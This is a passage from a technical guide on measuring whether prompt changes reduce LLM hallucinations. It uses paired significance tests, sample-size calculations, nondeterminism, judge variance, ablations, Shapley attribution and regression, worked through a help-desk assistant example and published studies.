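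The tasks covered legal hearsay, exam questions, contest mathematics, formatting instructions and removing private details from requests. None of them measured hallucination, but the same arithmetic applies to hallucination rates. GPT-5, which edited the prompts, had access to the questions in a working set and a validation set, including those its last edit had fixed or broken. In most runs, the researchers kept the prompt with the best validation score. They ran only the original and final prompts on a separate test set. The p-values below come from exact McNemar tests on the published counts.

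| Task and model | Validation gain (points) | Test gain (points) | Recovered | Regressed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Private details, GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 7 | 3 | 0.34 |
| Private details, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Formatting, GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Formatting, GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 12 | 2 | 0.01 |
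| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Exams, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 | 0.34 |
| Exams, GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 17 | 8 | 0.11 |

On the hearsay task, each model's score changed by only one question out of 49, but 13 individual outcomes changed for one model and 17 for the other. In five of the nine rows, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. The test score rose in seven rows, but only two of those gains are statistically significant at the 5% level.

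Across the 17 runs that ended with a rewritten prompt (counting each exam subject separately), accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 points on test questions. Validation accuracy rose in 12 of those runs, but test accuracy fell in three of those 12. A smaller gain on the test set is expected because GPT-5 learned from the validation questions and most runs used them to choose the prompt.

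Some churn may come from the models answering differently on a second run, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0. To check, they ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the 42 formatting questions with the same prompt, and one outcome changed. With a rewritten prompt, ten changed. The rewrite therefore probably caused most of those ten changes, but the check covers only one model on one task.

Mitra and Mahmud also tested the effect of telling GPT-5 which questions its last edit had fixed or broken. On the hearsay task, this feedback reduced churn on the working set from 5.2 to 3.1 questions per round, but test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without it. Low churn therefore isn't a sign of a better prompt, but churn is useful for finding questions that somebody should read. For the help desk, the two regressions might be trivial, or they might be answers that promise refunds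 the company doesn't give, and some of the 11 recoveries might be refusals.

### How many questions does the test need?

Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If a share $c$ of questions changes outcome and the net gain is $\delta$, the variance of the differences is $c-\delta^2$. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of questions needed is approximately

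$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(c-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

Suppose the team expects its next edit to change 10% of outcomes, with 7% recovering and 3% regressing. The expected net gain is 4 points, and $n = 7.85 \times 0.0984 / 0.0016 \approx 483$. A slightly more careful formula, which uses the larger variance that would apply if there were no gain, gives 488. The team should plan for about 490 questions, of which it would expect about 34 to recover and 15 to regress.

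| Share of outcomes that change | Net gain | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | about 1,950 |
| 10% | 4 points | about 490 |
| 10% | 8 points | about 115 |
| 20% | 4 points | about 970 |

Detecting a gain half as large requires about four times as many questions, and doubling the churn about doubles the number needed. If 10% of outcomes change in a 50-question test, that is five outcomes. Even if all five were recoveries, the exact test would give p = 0.06. The help desk could detect its 18-point gain with 50 questions, but it has little chance of detecting most later improvements with that many.

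The inputs to the sample-size calculation should come from earlier tests and from the smallest gain worth having, since a gain observed in a small test often overestimates the true gain. Calculators for independent samples can also mislead. Some return the number of questions per version, and a user who multiplies this by one minus the correlation between the versions gets about half the correct answer. In an example from Kotawala, with scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

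### Two sources of chance

A score depends on which questions the team drew and on which answers the model happened to generate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these data noise and prediction noise. For the score $A$ on a random question $x$ and a random generation $\epsilon$, the two variances add up:

$$\text{Var}[A] = \underbrace{\text{Var}_x\big[\text{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{choice of questions}} + \underbrace{\text{E}_x\big[\text{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{repeated generation}}$$

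If version A answers a question correctly 60% of the time, its result on that question may change from one run to the next even though the assistant hasn't changed. Repeating the question reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from testing only a sample of questions. McNemar's test on one run of each version accounts for both, as long as the questions are independent.

In Wang's comparisons of many pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming questions, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing reduced this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4. These comparisons all measured correctness, so the balance between prediction noise and data noise may be different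 for hallucinations.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

Identical prompts often get different answers even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the word, or piece of a word, with the highest probability. This happens because computers round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 would round to 1000, and adding another 4 would still give 1000. Adding 4 + 4 first would give 1008, which rounds to 1010.

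A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. A different order can change the rounding. Rounding alone wouldn't cause variation, because the same calculation in the same order gives the same result every time, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. If two words have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

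The wording of a response can change between runs without changing the verdict. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical across runs at temperature 0, depending on the model, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts flipped. Verdicts flipped more often in *WatchPoint* (2026), which tested models on web development. Between two runs of the same model at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail, probably because small differences have more chances to grow in long tasks.

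Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, the assistant might always answer a question correctly if it gets it right 60% of the time at its normal setting, and always get it wrong if its normal rate is 40%. The answers then vary less between runs, but the scores vary more between questions, and the average can shift too. The team should test the setting that customers will use.

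### Run the old version against itself

To measure prediction noise, the team runs version A twice on the same questions and counts how many outcomes flip. If $f$ of $n$ outcomes flip, the standard error of the difference between two runs is about $\sqrt{f}/n$. With four flips in 50 questions, the standard error is 4 points, so two runs of the same version could easily differ by 8 points. Wang recommends estimating the noise from individual questions, as this calculation does. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates based on the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on individual questions.

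Results on individual questions can also vary a lot between runs even when the total score is fairly stable. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 questions about chemistry simulations, one system's score had a standard deviation of only 4.1 points between runs, but 59% of the questions had mixed results over four runs. Noise also differs between models. *DecoyCount* (2026) ran each model three times before comparing any, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points depending on the model and test condition. The team should therefore rerun version B too.

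Alternating between A and B during testing is also sensible. If A runs on Monday and B on Tuesday, a temporary fault at the provider could look like a difference between versions. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its noise estimate, which came from only two runs.

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise but leaves data noise unchanged. With $K$ answers per question from each version, Miller's formula for the standard error is

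$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}\right)},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance between questions in the true difference, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances between repeated answers. Suppose both help-desk versions flip on four questions between runs. Ten runs of each would cut the standard error from 6.8 points to about 5.7, and even unlimited runs would only cut it to 5.5. Using 500 different questions once each would take the same number of answers and cut it to about 2.2.

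Averaging several answers to each question is more useful when prediction noise dominates or new questions are hard to get. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The team must average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error, because ten answers to one question aren't ten independent tests.

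### Error that more questions don't remove

Every run may share the same judge, the same judging instructions and the same settings. If another reasonable choice would have given a different result, more questions only produce a more precise estimate for that one setup. In simplified form, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, writes the variance of an average score from $N$ questions, $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ judges as

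$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M}+\text{interactions}.$$

Increasing $N$ shrinks the first term but not the second or third. Messing tested this on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, scored by three LLM judges under five prompt wordings. He took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the true value and checked how often an ordinary 95% interval from a single combination contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the interval narrowed around that combination's own average. The test shows that the combinations disagree, but it can't show which of them is right.

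The main source of variation depends on the task. For 141 responses in a safety test, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. On multiple-choice questions, which were scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions were the largest source of variation.

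Repeated generation contributed less than 0.5% in Messing's safety test, but the design had already averaged over many repeats. A single run could still be noisy, so the figure need not conflict with Wang's results.

Small changes to the prompt can also change which questions pass. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 tasks at temperature 0, with four versions of each request that differed only in details such as spacing or neutral labels. A calculation from their published figures shows that two versions gave different outcomes in 0.3% to 4.4% of cases, and two reruns of the same version in at most about 1.3%. The paper reports that the edits caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns, but that ratio is misleading because it compares the spread of individual outcomes between versions with the spread of whole-test averages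 between reruns.

The help-desk team can check whether B's lead depends on the judge by rescoring the stored answers with a second judge and a reworded judging prompt.

### Showing that a change did no harm

Sometimes the team only wants to know that a change hasn't made the assistant worse, for example after shortening the prompt to save money. A non-significant McNemar test doesn't show this, because a small test can easily miss real harm.

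Before a non-inferiority test, the team chooses a margin, which is the largest loss it would accept. With a margin of 5 points, the change passes if the lower end of the paired interval for new minus old is above −5 points. Suppose the shorter prompt causes two recoveries and two regressions in 50 questions. The average difference is zero, but the interval runs from −8 to +8 points, so the change fails. With 16 of each in 400 questions, the interval is about −3 to +3 points, and the change passes. If 8% of questions change result, as in both examples, a harmless change has about an 80% chance of passing with 250 questions.

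If no outcomes change between versions, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is as misleading as it is for a single version. When none of 50 questions regresses, the true regression rate could still be as high as 5.8%, the same 95% upper bound as for the hallucination rate after 50 clean answers.

An average can also hide a serious regression behind several trivial recoveries. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends freezing a set of important cases and past failures and running it automatically whenever the model, prompt, retrieval or documents change significantly. Because a single changed result may be noise, the help-desk team should rerun each regressed question several times on both versions. If A gets the refund question right in ten out of ten runs and B in only three, the regression is real even if the average improved.

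## How can the effect of one change be separated from the others?

Version B gave nine more hallucination-free answers than version A, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the whole gain. But the paired test compares complete versions, so it would give the same p-value whether the few-shot examples, the guardrail or the provider's model update caused the gain. Statisticians call such changes confounded, because they happened together and any of them could explain the result. To separate their effects, the team has to test configurations that include only some of the changes, even though it never meant to release them.

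### What else moved between the versions

The team knows of three changes, but there may be others. For example, someone may have added help pages to the document store or updated the LLM judge. The team can detect each possible change with a bridging run, which is an extra run that differs in only one part from a run the team already has.

| What may have changed | Run that exposes it |
|---|---|
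| The provider's model | The old prompt and settings on the updated model |
| The documents or the search index | Both versions with the same saved passages in place of a live search |
| Sampling settings | The new version with the old settings |
| The judge | The stored answers from both versions, labelled again by one judge |
| The question set | Both versions on the same frozen set |
| Nothing | The old version, run twice |

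The model is the hardest part to keep track of. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, describe how providers alter hosted models without changing the version name. In August 2025, for example, routing errors at Anthropic affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In their own small test, database code from the same model passed every check one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change but note that an outsider can't tell new model weights from a new safety policy, a server change or ordinary randomness.

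They recommend storing the model's name and the time with every result. Commey advises pinning the model, which means requesting a fixed, dated version where the provider offers one. The team then decides when the model changes and can avoid changing the prompt in the same week. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, rates changing the model and the prompt at the same time as the riskiest kind of update.

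Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) warn in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a new judge can change scores even when the answers stay the same. A single correction for strictness won't always fix this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new judge can also rank the same answers differently, in which case the only remedy is to rescore them.

### The help desk's bridging runs

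Suppose the team checks the documents, settings, judge and questions and finds them unchanged. It then makes two bridging runs.

| Run | Model | Examples | Guardrail | Hallucination-free, of 50 | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | old | no | no | 38 | – |
| First bridge | updated | no | no | 43 | +5 |
| Second bridge | updated | yes | no | 45 | +2 |
| Version B | updated | yes | yes | 47 | +2 |

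Five of the nine answers gained came after the model update, which the team didn't make. The examples account for two, though the team was inclined to credit them for the improvement.

Even those two are doubtful, because with four flips between repeat runs, as before, the standard error is two answers, the same size as each of the later steps. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a chance difference of that size. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 in a full rerun of the identical configuration at temperature 0.

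McNemar's test doesn't show any individual step to be statistically significant either, although the total gain is. A step with a net gain of two gives p = 0.5 at best, when there are two recoveries and no regressions. The step of five gives p = 0.06 at best. Confirming one of the later steps, a gain of 4 points, would take about 490 questions if 10% of outcomes change.

Reviewers can isolate the guardrail's effect without a second run if the application saves each draft before the guardrail acts. They label both the draft and the final answer from the same run. Any difference between the two comes from the guardrail, because the model generated the answer only once. This method doesn't work for the examples, which change the draft itself.

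### Eighteen experiments on clinical notes

The standard advice is to change one thing at a time. In their study of medical summaries, Asgari and colleagues required each experiment to use the same inputs as its baseline and aimed to alter only one parameter. All of them worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes.

The study had 18 experiments, each with 25 notes on doctor-patient consultations. Most used transcripts of mock consultations from a public data set and a pinned version of GPT-4 at temperature 0. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Altogether they labelled 12,999 note sentences for hallucinations and 49,590 transcript sentences for omissions. Errors counted as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that definition, 44% of the hallucinations and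 17% of the omissions were major.

The overall hallucination rate of 1.47% averages over good prompts, bad prompts and, in Experiment 17, notes that doctors wrote themselves, so it doesn't describe any one version. Experiment 5 alone accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences.

Comparisons between experiments are more informative. Experiment 3 tested a prompt with separate parts for the task, the template and the style. Experiment 8 used a revised version of that prompt. In Experiment 5, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note.

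| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3 | Experiment 8 (revised prompt) | Experiment 5 (facts first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

Asgari and colleagues report the change from Experiment 3 to Experiment 8 as a 75% reduction in major hallucinations. That is a fall from four to one. If errors were independent and equally likely under either prompt, a split at least as uneven as four to one would be common:

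$$2\times\frac{\binom{5}{0}+\binom{5}{1}}{2^5} = \frac{12}{32} \approx 0.38$$

Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, which is better evidence of an improvement (p ≈ 0.02 by the same calculation). Errors cluster within notes, so the true p-values are probably higher.

Even if the whole improvement is real, its cause is unclear, because the two prompts differ in at least five ways. The revised prompt drops a warning that "every decision you take is life or death" and a rule against linking conditions to causes. It also replaces the template, adds an instruction to leave out empty sections, and adds style rules, such as listing every important symptom the patient doesn't have. Asgari and colleagues credit the style rules and a new option to mark a problem's status as "unknown". They may be right, but no experiment tested those two changes without the others.

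The one-parameter rule doesn't isolate the effect of a single edit if the whole prompt counts as one parameter, because a team can then rewrite every line and still follow the rule. A series of four experiments in which GPT-4 filled in a structured form has the same problem, since the second experiment added eleven style rules at once. Between the first and last experiments, major omissions fell from 61 to none, which is far too large a change to be chance. Hallucinations fell from four to three, which is too small a change to be evidence of improvement.

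The rise from four major hallucinations to 25 in Experiment 5 is much harder to attribute to luck (p ≈ 0.0001 if errors are independent). Minor hallucinations also rose, from five to 29. Experiment 5 probably differs from Experiment 3 in more than the extraction step, but it also did worse than Experiment 1, the original baseline, so the extraction step is the most likely cause. Extracting facts first also did poorly at first in Freeman and colleagues' tests. A step like this sounds as if it should reduce hallucinations, which is a good reason to test it separately before combining it with other changes.

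### Add one, remove one, or test every combination

With two changes, a team can test every combination in four runs. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, did this for an instruction and a gate. The instruction, placed in the system prompt, told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The gate was a guardrail that scored how poorly supported each answer was:

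$$S = 1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

Here $A$ is the agreement among three answers to the same question, $P$ is the overlap between answers to the original question and a rephrased one, and $C$ is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocked the answer if $S$ was above 0.55.

Hintsanen wrote 50 questions by hand, ten for each of five types: answerable, unanswerable, with conflicting sources, with related text that lacks the answer, and unanswerable with pressure to answer. For the four types with no supported answer, any response except an abstention counted as a hallucination.

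| Hallucination rate | Neither | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

An add-one test starts from the plain system and adds each component by itself. For GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone lowers the rate by 38 points and the gate alone lowers it by 18. These effects add up to 56 points, but the two components together lower the rate by only 38.

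A remove-one test, the usual form of ablation, starts from the full system and removes one change at a time. Removing the instruction raises the hallucination rate by 20 points, and removing the gate doesn't raise it. The two effects now add up to only 20 points, and the gate looks useless.

Both tests are valid. Adding one component shows its effect by itself, and removing one shows what the current system would lose without it. The results differ because the instruction and the gate prevent many of the same hallucinations.

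Remove-one tests are useful for finding faults in a product that already has many parts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a search for the cause of complaints about its coding agent. Three changes made between early March and mid-April had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Two unrelated experiments made one of the faults harder to reproduce. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and found that a new limit on response length had lowered one evaluation score by 3%. That instruction had earlier passed several weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations, so the remove-one test found the fault partly because it used more evaluations.

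### Interaction and the division of credit

The interaction measures how much one component's effect depends on whether the other is present. If $y_{IG}$ is the hallucination rate, with 1 or 0 showing whether the instruction and the gate are present, the interaction for GPT-4o-mini is

$$y_{11}-y_{10}-y_{01}+y_{00} = 0-0-20+38 = 18 \text{ points}.$$

The gate removes 18 points less when the instruction is already there. If the interaction were zero, the combined effect would be the sum of the two separate effects.

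With an interaction, credit depends on the order in which someone installs the components. If the instruction goes first, it gets 38 points and the gate gets none. If the gate goes first, it gets 18 points and the instruction gets 20. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

$$\phi_{\text{instruction}} = \frac{38+20}{2} = 29, \qquad \phi_{\text{gate}} = \frac{0+18}{2} = 9$$

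These shares add up to the full 38 points, so they are suitable for reporting how much each change contributed. They are a poor guide to which changes to remove. The gate's share is nine points, but switching it off would not reduce the gain on these questions.

The split also depends on the mix of questions. When sources conflicted, the gate stopped only three of GPT-4o-mini's ten hallucinations, because the model picked one source and repeated its claim consistently. The gate's Shapley share of the improvement is 15% on those questions and a third on the other 40, so a test set with more conflicting sources would give the same gate a smaller share.

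Hintsanen concludes that nearly eliminating hallucinations required both components. The table doesn't support that for GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, which reached 0% with the instruction alone. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the gate's extra benefit was one question in 50. A second test, with 100 questions and no supporting text, provides better evidence for the gate as a backup. GPT-3.5-turbo answered 38 questions despite the instruction, and none with both components. GPT-4o-mini answered none with the instruction alone but two with both. A gate can only block answers, so those two must come from generating the responses again, which is another sign that a difference of two can be noise.

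The study is a small demonstration that used ten questions of each type and one wording of the instruction, with no significance tests and models that are now well out of date. Its arithmetic still works for a current application, but its percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for one.

### Three changes or more

Banks face the same problem when a loss forecast changes after they update the loan data, the economic scenario and the model. Analysts often replace one input at a time, rerun the forecast and credit that input with the resulting change. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) calls this a walk. The help desk's sequence of 38, 43, 45 and 47 is also a walk. The steps in a walk always add up to the total change, but replacing the inputs in another order could credit them with different amounts.

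For $k$ changes, let $v(S)$ be the gain when only the changes in the set $S$ are in place. The Shapley value of change $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the changes in $S$ come before $i$. The calculation needs a score for each of the $2^k$ combinations of changes, or eight scores for three changes and 1,024 for ten.

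The help-desk team has scores for four of the eight combinations. Three of the missing combinations use the old model, so the team can't run them if the provider has retired it. The team can still test the fourth, which is the updated model with the guardrail but no examples. That test would complete a two-by-two experiment on the updated model and let the team divide the last four answers fairly between the examples and the guardrail.

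Mei and Lin add that every combination has to make sense. If the new examples cite help pages that the old search index doesn't contain, testing them with the old index measures a fault that no customer would see. It is better to treat the examples and the index as a single change, and to choose such groupings before seeing the results.

Random variation also affects the shares. *llmSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to parts of a prompt, warns that these values can lose some of their mathematical guarantees when a model's output changes between runs. A factorial experiment partly compensates by using every run to estimate every effect. If the difference between two help-desk runs has a standard error of 4 points, the average effect of one component in a two-by-two experiment has a standard error of 2.8 points. The standard error of the interaction is twice that, 5.7 points, so detecting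 an interaction takes about four times as many answers as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### Regression with interaction terms

A regression estimates all the effects together and can handle an uneven number of runs per combination. For outcomes that are either hallucinated or clean, the usual choice is logistic regression. With $p$ for the probability of a hallucination, and $M$, $E$ and $G$ equal to 1 when the model update, the examples and the guardrail are present, a model for the help desk is

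$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0+\beta_M M+\beta_E E+\beta_G G+\beta_{EG}\,EG+u_q.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Each coefficient shows how much a component shifts it, and $\beta_{EG}$ is the interaction between the examples and the guardrail. Every run uses the same questions, so the term $u_q$ accounts for some being harder than others. Adding a product such as $ME$ would test whether the examples work differently on the updated model.

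Whether two components interact can depend on the scale used. In Hintsanen's test of GPT-3.5-turbo, the interaction is 24 percentage points, which seems very large. But a rate can't fall below zero, so the component added second always has fewer hallucinations left to prevent. If the two effects added up on the log-odds scale, the rate with both components would be 2%. The observed rate was 4%, a difference of one question. The interaction coefficient is 0.73, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the answers are treated as independent, so there is no clear sign of an interaction on this scale. The same calculation can't be done for GPT-4o-mini because two of the rates are zero, which makes their log-odds infinite. Software can avoid this problem by penalising very large coefficients.

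*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) applied regression to 8,192 prompts, all ending in the same question, "3+2=". The prompts covered every way of including at most one of seven instructions and any number of ten worked examples, of which five were correct sums and five were wrong. The score was the probability that the model's next word would be "5", divided by its probability when the prompt contained only the question. Because this score is continuous, the researchers used ordinary linear regression, though their framework includes a logistic version for yes-or-no scores.

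All five wrong examples lowered the score in both models tested, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Correct examples usually raised it, but by less. The instructions had erratic effects. "Pretend you're a math expert" slightly helped Mistral-7B and badly hurt GPT-OSS-20B, while "To do addition, subtract the two numbers" slightly helped both. Wrong examples also interacted: in most of the pairs that the researchers' selection method kept, two wrong examples together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. (How much good examples help on realistic tasks is a separate question.)

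Without interactions, the regressions explained 72% and 77% of the variation in scores, but they overestimated the score of the question alone. That score is 1 by definition, and the regressions predicted 1.6 for Mistral-7B and 3.3 for GPT-OSS-20B. A regression that describes the average prompt well can therefore be wrong about the plain prompt that a team starts from. Because all 8,192 prompts contain the same question, the results provide almost no evidence about how the effects vary between questions.

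Adding interaction terms to a regression can make its predictions worse. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tool use, memory, step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection. The main task was answering questions that require several facts, scored by word overlap with the correct answer. A regression with only the five separate effects explained 92% of the variation in scores. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this to 94%, but lowered the variation explained for combinations left out of the fit from 87% to 75%. With 16 coefficients and 32 scores, the larger regression was fitting noise. The simpler one probably did well largely because tool use mattered far more than anything else.

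Some interactions in Liu's data were still large enough to affect decisions. Over ten runs, adding self-reflection to tool use lowered a small Llama model's score from 0.233 to 0.193. In a single run of a larger Llama model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441. An ablation result from one model may not hold after the model is updated, so the help-desk team should measure the effect of its examples on the model that customers now use.

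### Testing a fraction of the combinations

Ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, too many for most teams to test. A fractional design tests a balanced selection of them. For the help desk's three changes, four runs would be enough, one with none of the changes and one with each possible pair. Each change is present in two runs and absent from two, and its estimated effect is the difference between the average hallucination rates with and without it.

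But this design makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. The estimate for the model update also includes the interaction between the examples and the guardrail. A small interaction barely affects the estimate. But if the examples and the guardrail prevent the same hallucinations, as the instruction and the gate did in Hintsanen's test, the estimate is wrong, and repeating the same four runs won't correct it.

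Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, tested a related design on 15 prompt components for school mathematics problems, such as "Think through this step by step" and "Define variables and set up equations before computing". Each prompt contained exactly three components, giving 455 possible prompts. The researchers compared nine ways of selecting 21 of these prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same 200 problems with each selected prompt. For each selection method, they then built one prompt from the three best-ranked components and another from the three worst-ranked, and tested both on new problems.

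Eight of the nine designs were good at finding harmful components. Their worst-ranked prompts lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.1 points from a baseline of about 83%. Finding helpful components was much harder. The largest gain from any best-ranked prompt was 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6, and a random selection of prompts did about as well as most of the balanced ones. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the high baseline, which left little room for improvement. The help desk also has little room to improve, at 43 out of 50. A small fractional experiment could help the team detect a damaging instruction, but it probably couldn't show which of several good ones caused an improvement.

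### Live tests, and records from before and after

A randomised live test compares versions on real traffic. The application assigns each customer at random to one version, and reviewers label a sample of answers from each group without knowing which version produced them. Both groups use the assistant in the same weeks, so a holiday rush or an unannounced model update affects both. Random assignment also balances differences that nobody recorded. The team should assign customers rather than individual messages, because a customer who switched versions mid-conversation would carry one version's answers into the other.

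Live tests can be factorial as well. If the application decides separately and at random whether each customer gets the examples and whether each gets the guardrail, every customer contributes to both estimates. The disadvantage is that the answers are no longer paired, since the two groups ask different questions. Detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 10% to 6% with 80% power takes about 720 labelled answers per group. It may also be wrong to withhold the guardrail if that could cost customers money. The team can then test it on saved drafts instead.

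Many teams have only records from before and after a release. With such records, $M$, $E$ and $G$ in the help desk regression are all 0 for version A and all 1 for version B. The data determine only the sum $\beta_M+\beta_E+\beta_G+\beta_{EG}$, and every way of dividing it among the four coefficients fits equally well. Raising the number of questions from 50 to 5,000 would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it.

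Statistical software may divide a gain between two changes even when the data can't separate their effects. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) studied public results for coding agents, each of which combines a model with a scaffold, the software that runs the model. Most entries on one leaderboard had a model and a scaffold that appeared nowhere else, so the data couldn't separate the two. An analysis of all the entries still attributed 38% of the variation in ability to scaffolds. Among models and scaffolds that appeared in several combinations, scaffolds accounted for only 5% to 14% of the variation and models for 81% to 91%.

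Comparisons with older published figures have the same weakness. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best prompts made fewer errors than doctors do, partly because an earlier study had found one error and four omissions per human-written note. The 25 notes in Experiment 8 had ten major omissions, but the earlier study didn't grade errors by severity. When minor omissions are included, the Experiment 8 notes had 3.4 omissions each, much closer to the human figure. The notes that doctors wrote for Experiment 17 are a fairer comparison, because the same kind of reviewers labelled them by the same rules. The doctors' notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions than the model's.

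The team can still use version A's stored answers after the provider retires the old model. The bridging runs also need the updated model, so the team has to do them before the provider replaces it too.

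## How much do instructions and few-shot examples reduce hallucination?

In the help desk's bridging runs, the few-shot examples added two hallucination-free answers out of 50, a gain that could be due to chance. Published tests have found that small changes to a prompt can have much larger effects, some of them harmful. Examples can lower a hallucination rate in several ways, some of which don't make any statement more accurate.

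### What an example can change

Suppose the help desk's prompt contains three examples. The first answers a question about storage and links to the help page. The second declines a question about future prices because no document covers it. The third explains in two short sentences how to cancel. The table lists what such examples might do and how the team could test for each effect.

| What the examples may do | How that changes the measured rate | Control |
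|---|---|---|
| Teach a format | The judge accepts answers that it used to reject for their layout | No examples, but a plain instruction that describes the format |
| Show when to decline | Refusals replace hallucinations, and perhaps some correct answers too | Examples of equal length in which every question gets an answer |
| Shorten the answers | Each answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong | No examples, but a word limit that produces the same average length |
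| Supply facts | The model repeats a fact from the prompt that the search failed to find | Examples about an invented product |
| Invite copying | The model repeats an example's answer, link or label | The same examples in a shuffled order |

The plain instruction is the cheapest control to run and often the most useful, because an example may only restate a rule at greater length. If "say so when the documents don't cover the question" works as well as an example of a refusal, the team can drop the example and pay for a shorter prompt.

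Examples also make a prompt longer, which could affect the answers by itself. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, controlled for this in a pilot study of six models and eight biotechnology abstracts. Some prompts repeated one or two key sentences from the abstract, and others repeated one or two random ones. If key sentences reduce hallucinations more than random ones do, the extra length can't be the whole reason. Eight abstracts are too few for a precise estimate, but the help desk could copy the design by replacing its examples with equally long ones about an unrelated subject.

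A test of one set of examples is also weak evidence about other sets. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, with prompts containing 100, 200 or 300. The zero-shot prompts already specified the answer format, which is a sensible control. But the examples stayed the same throughout the evaluation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of having examples from the effect of those particular ones.

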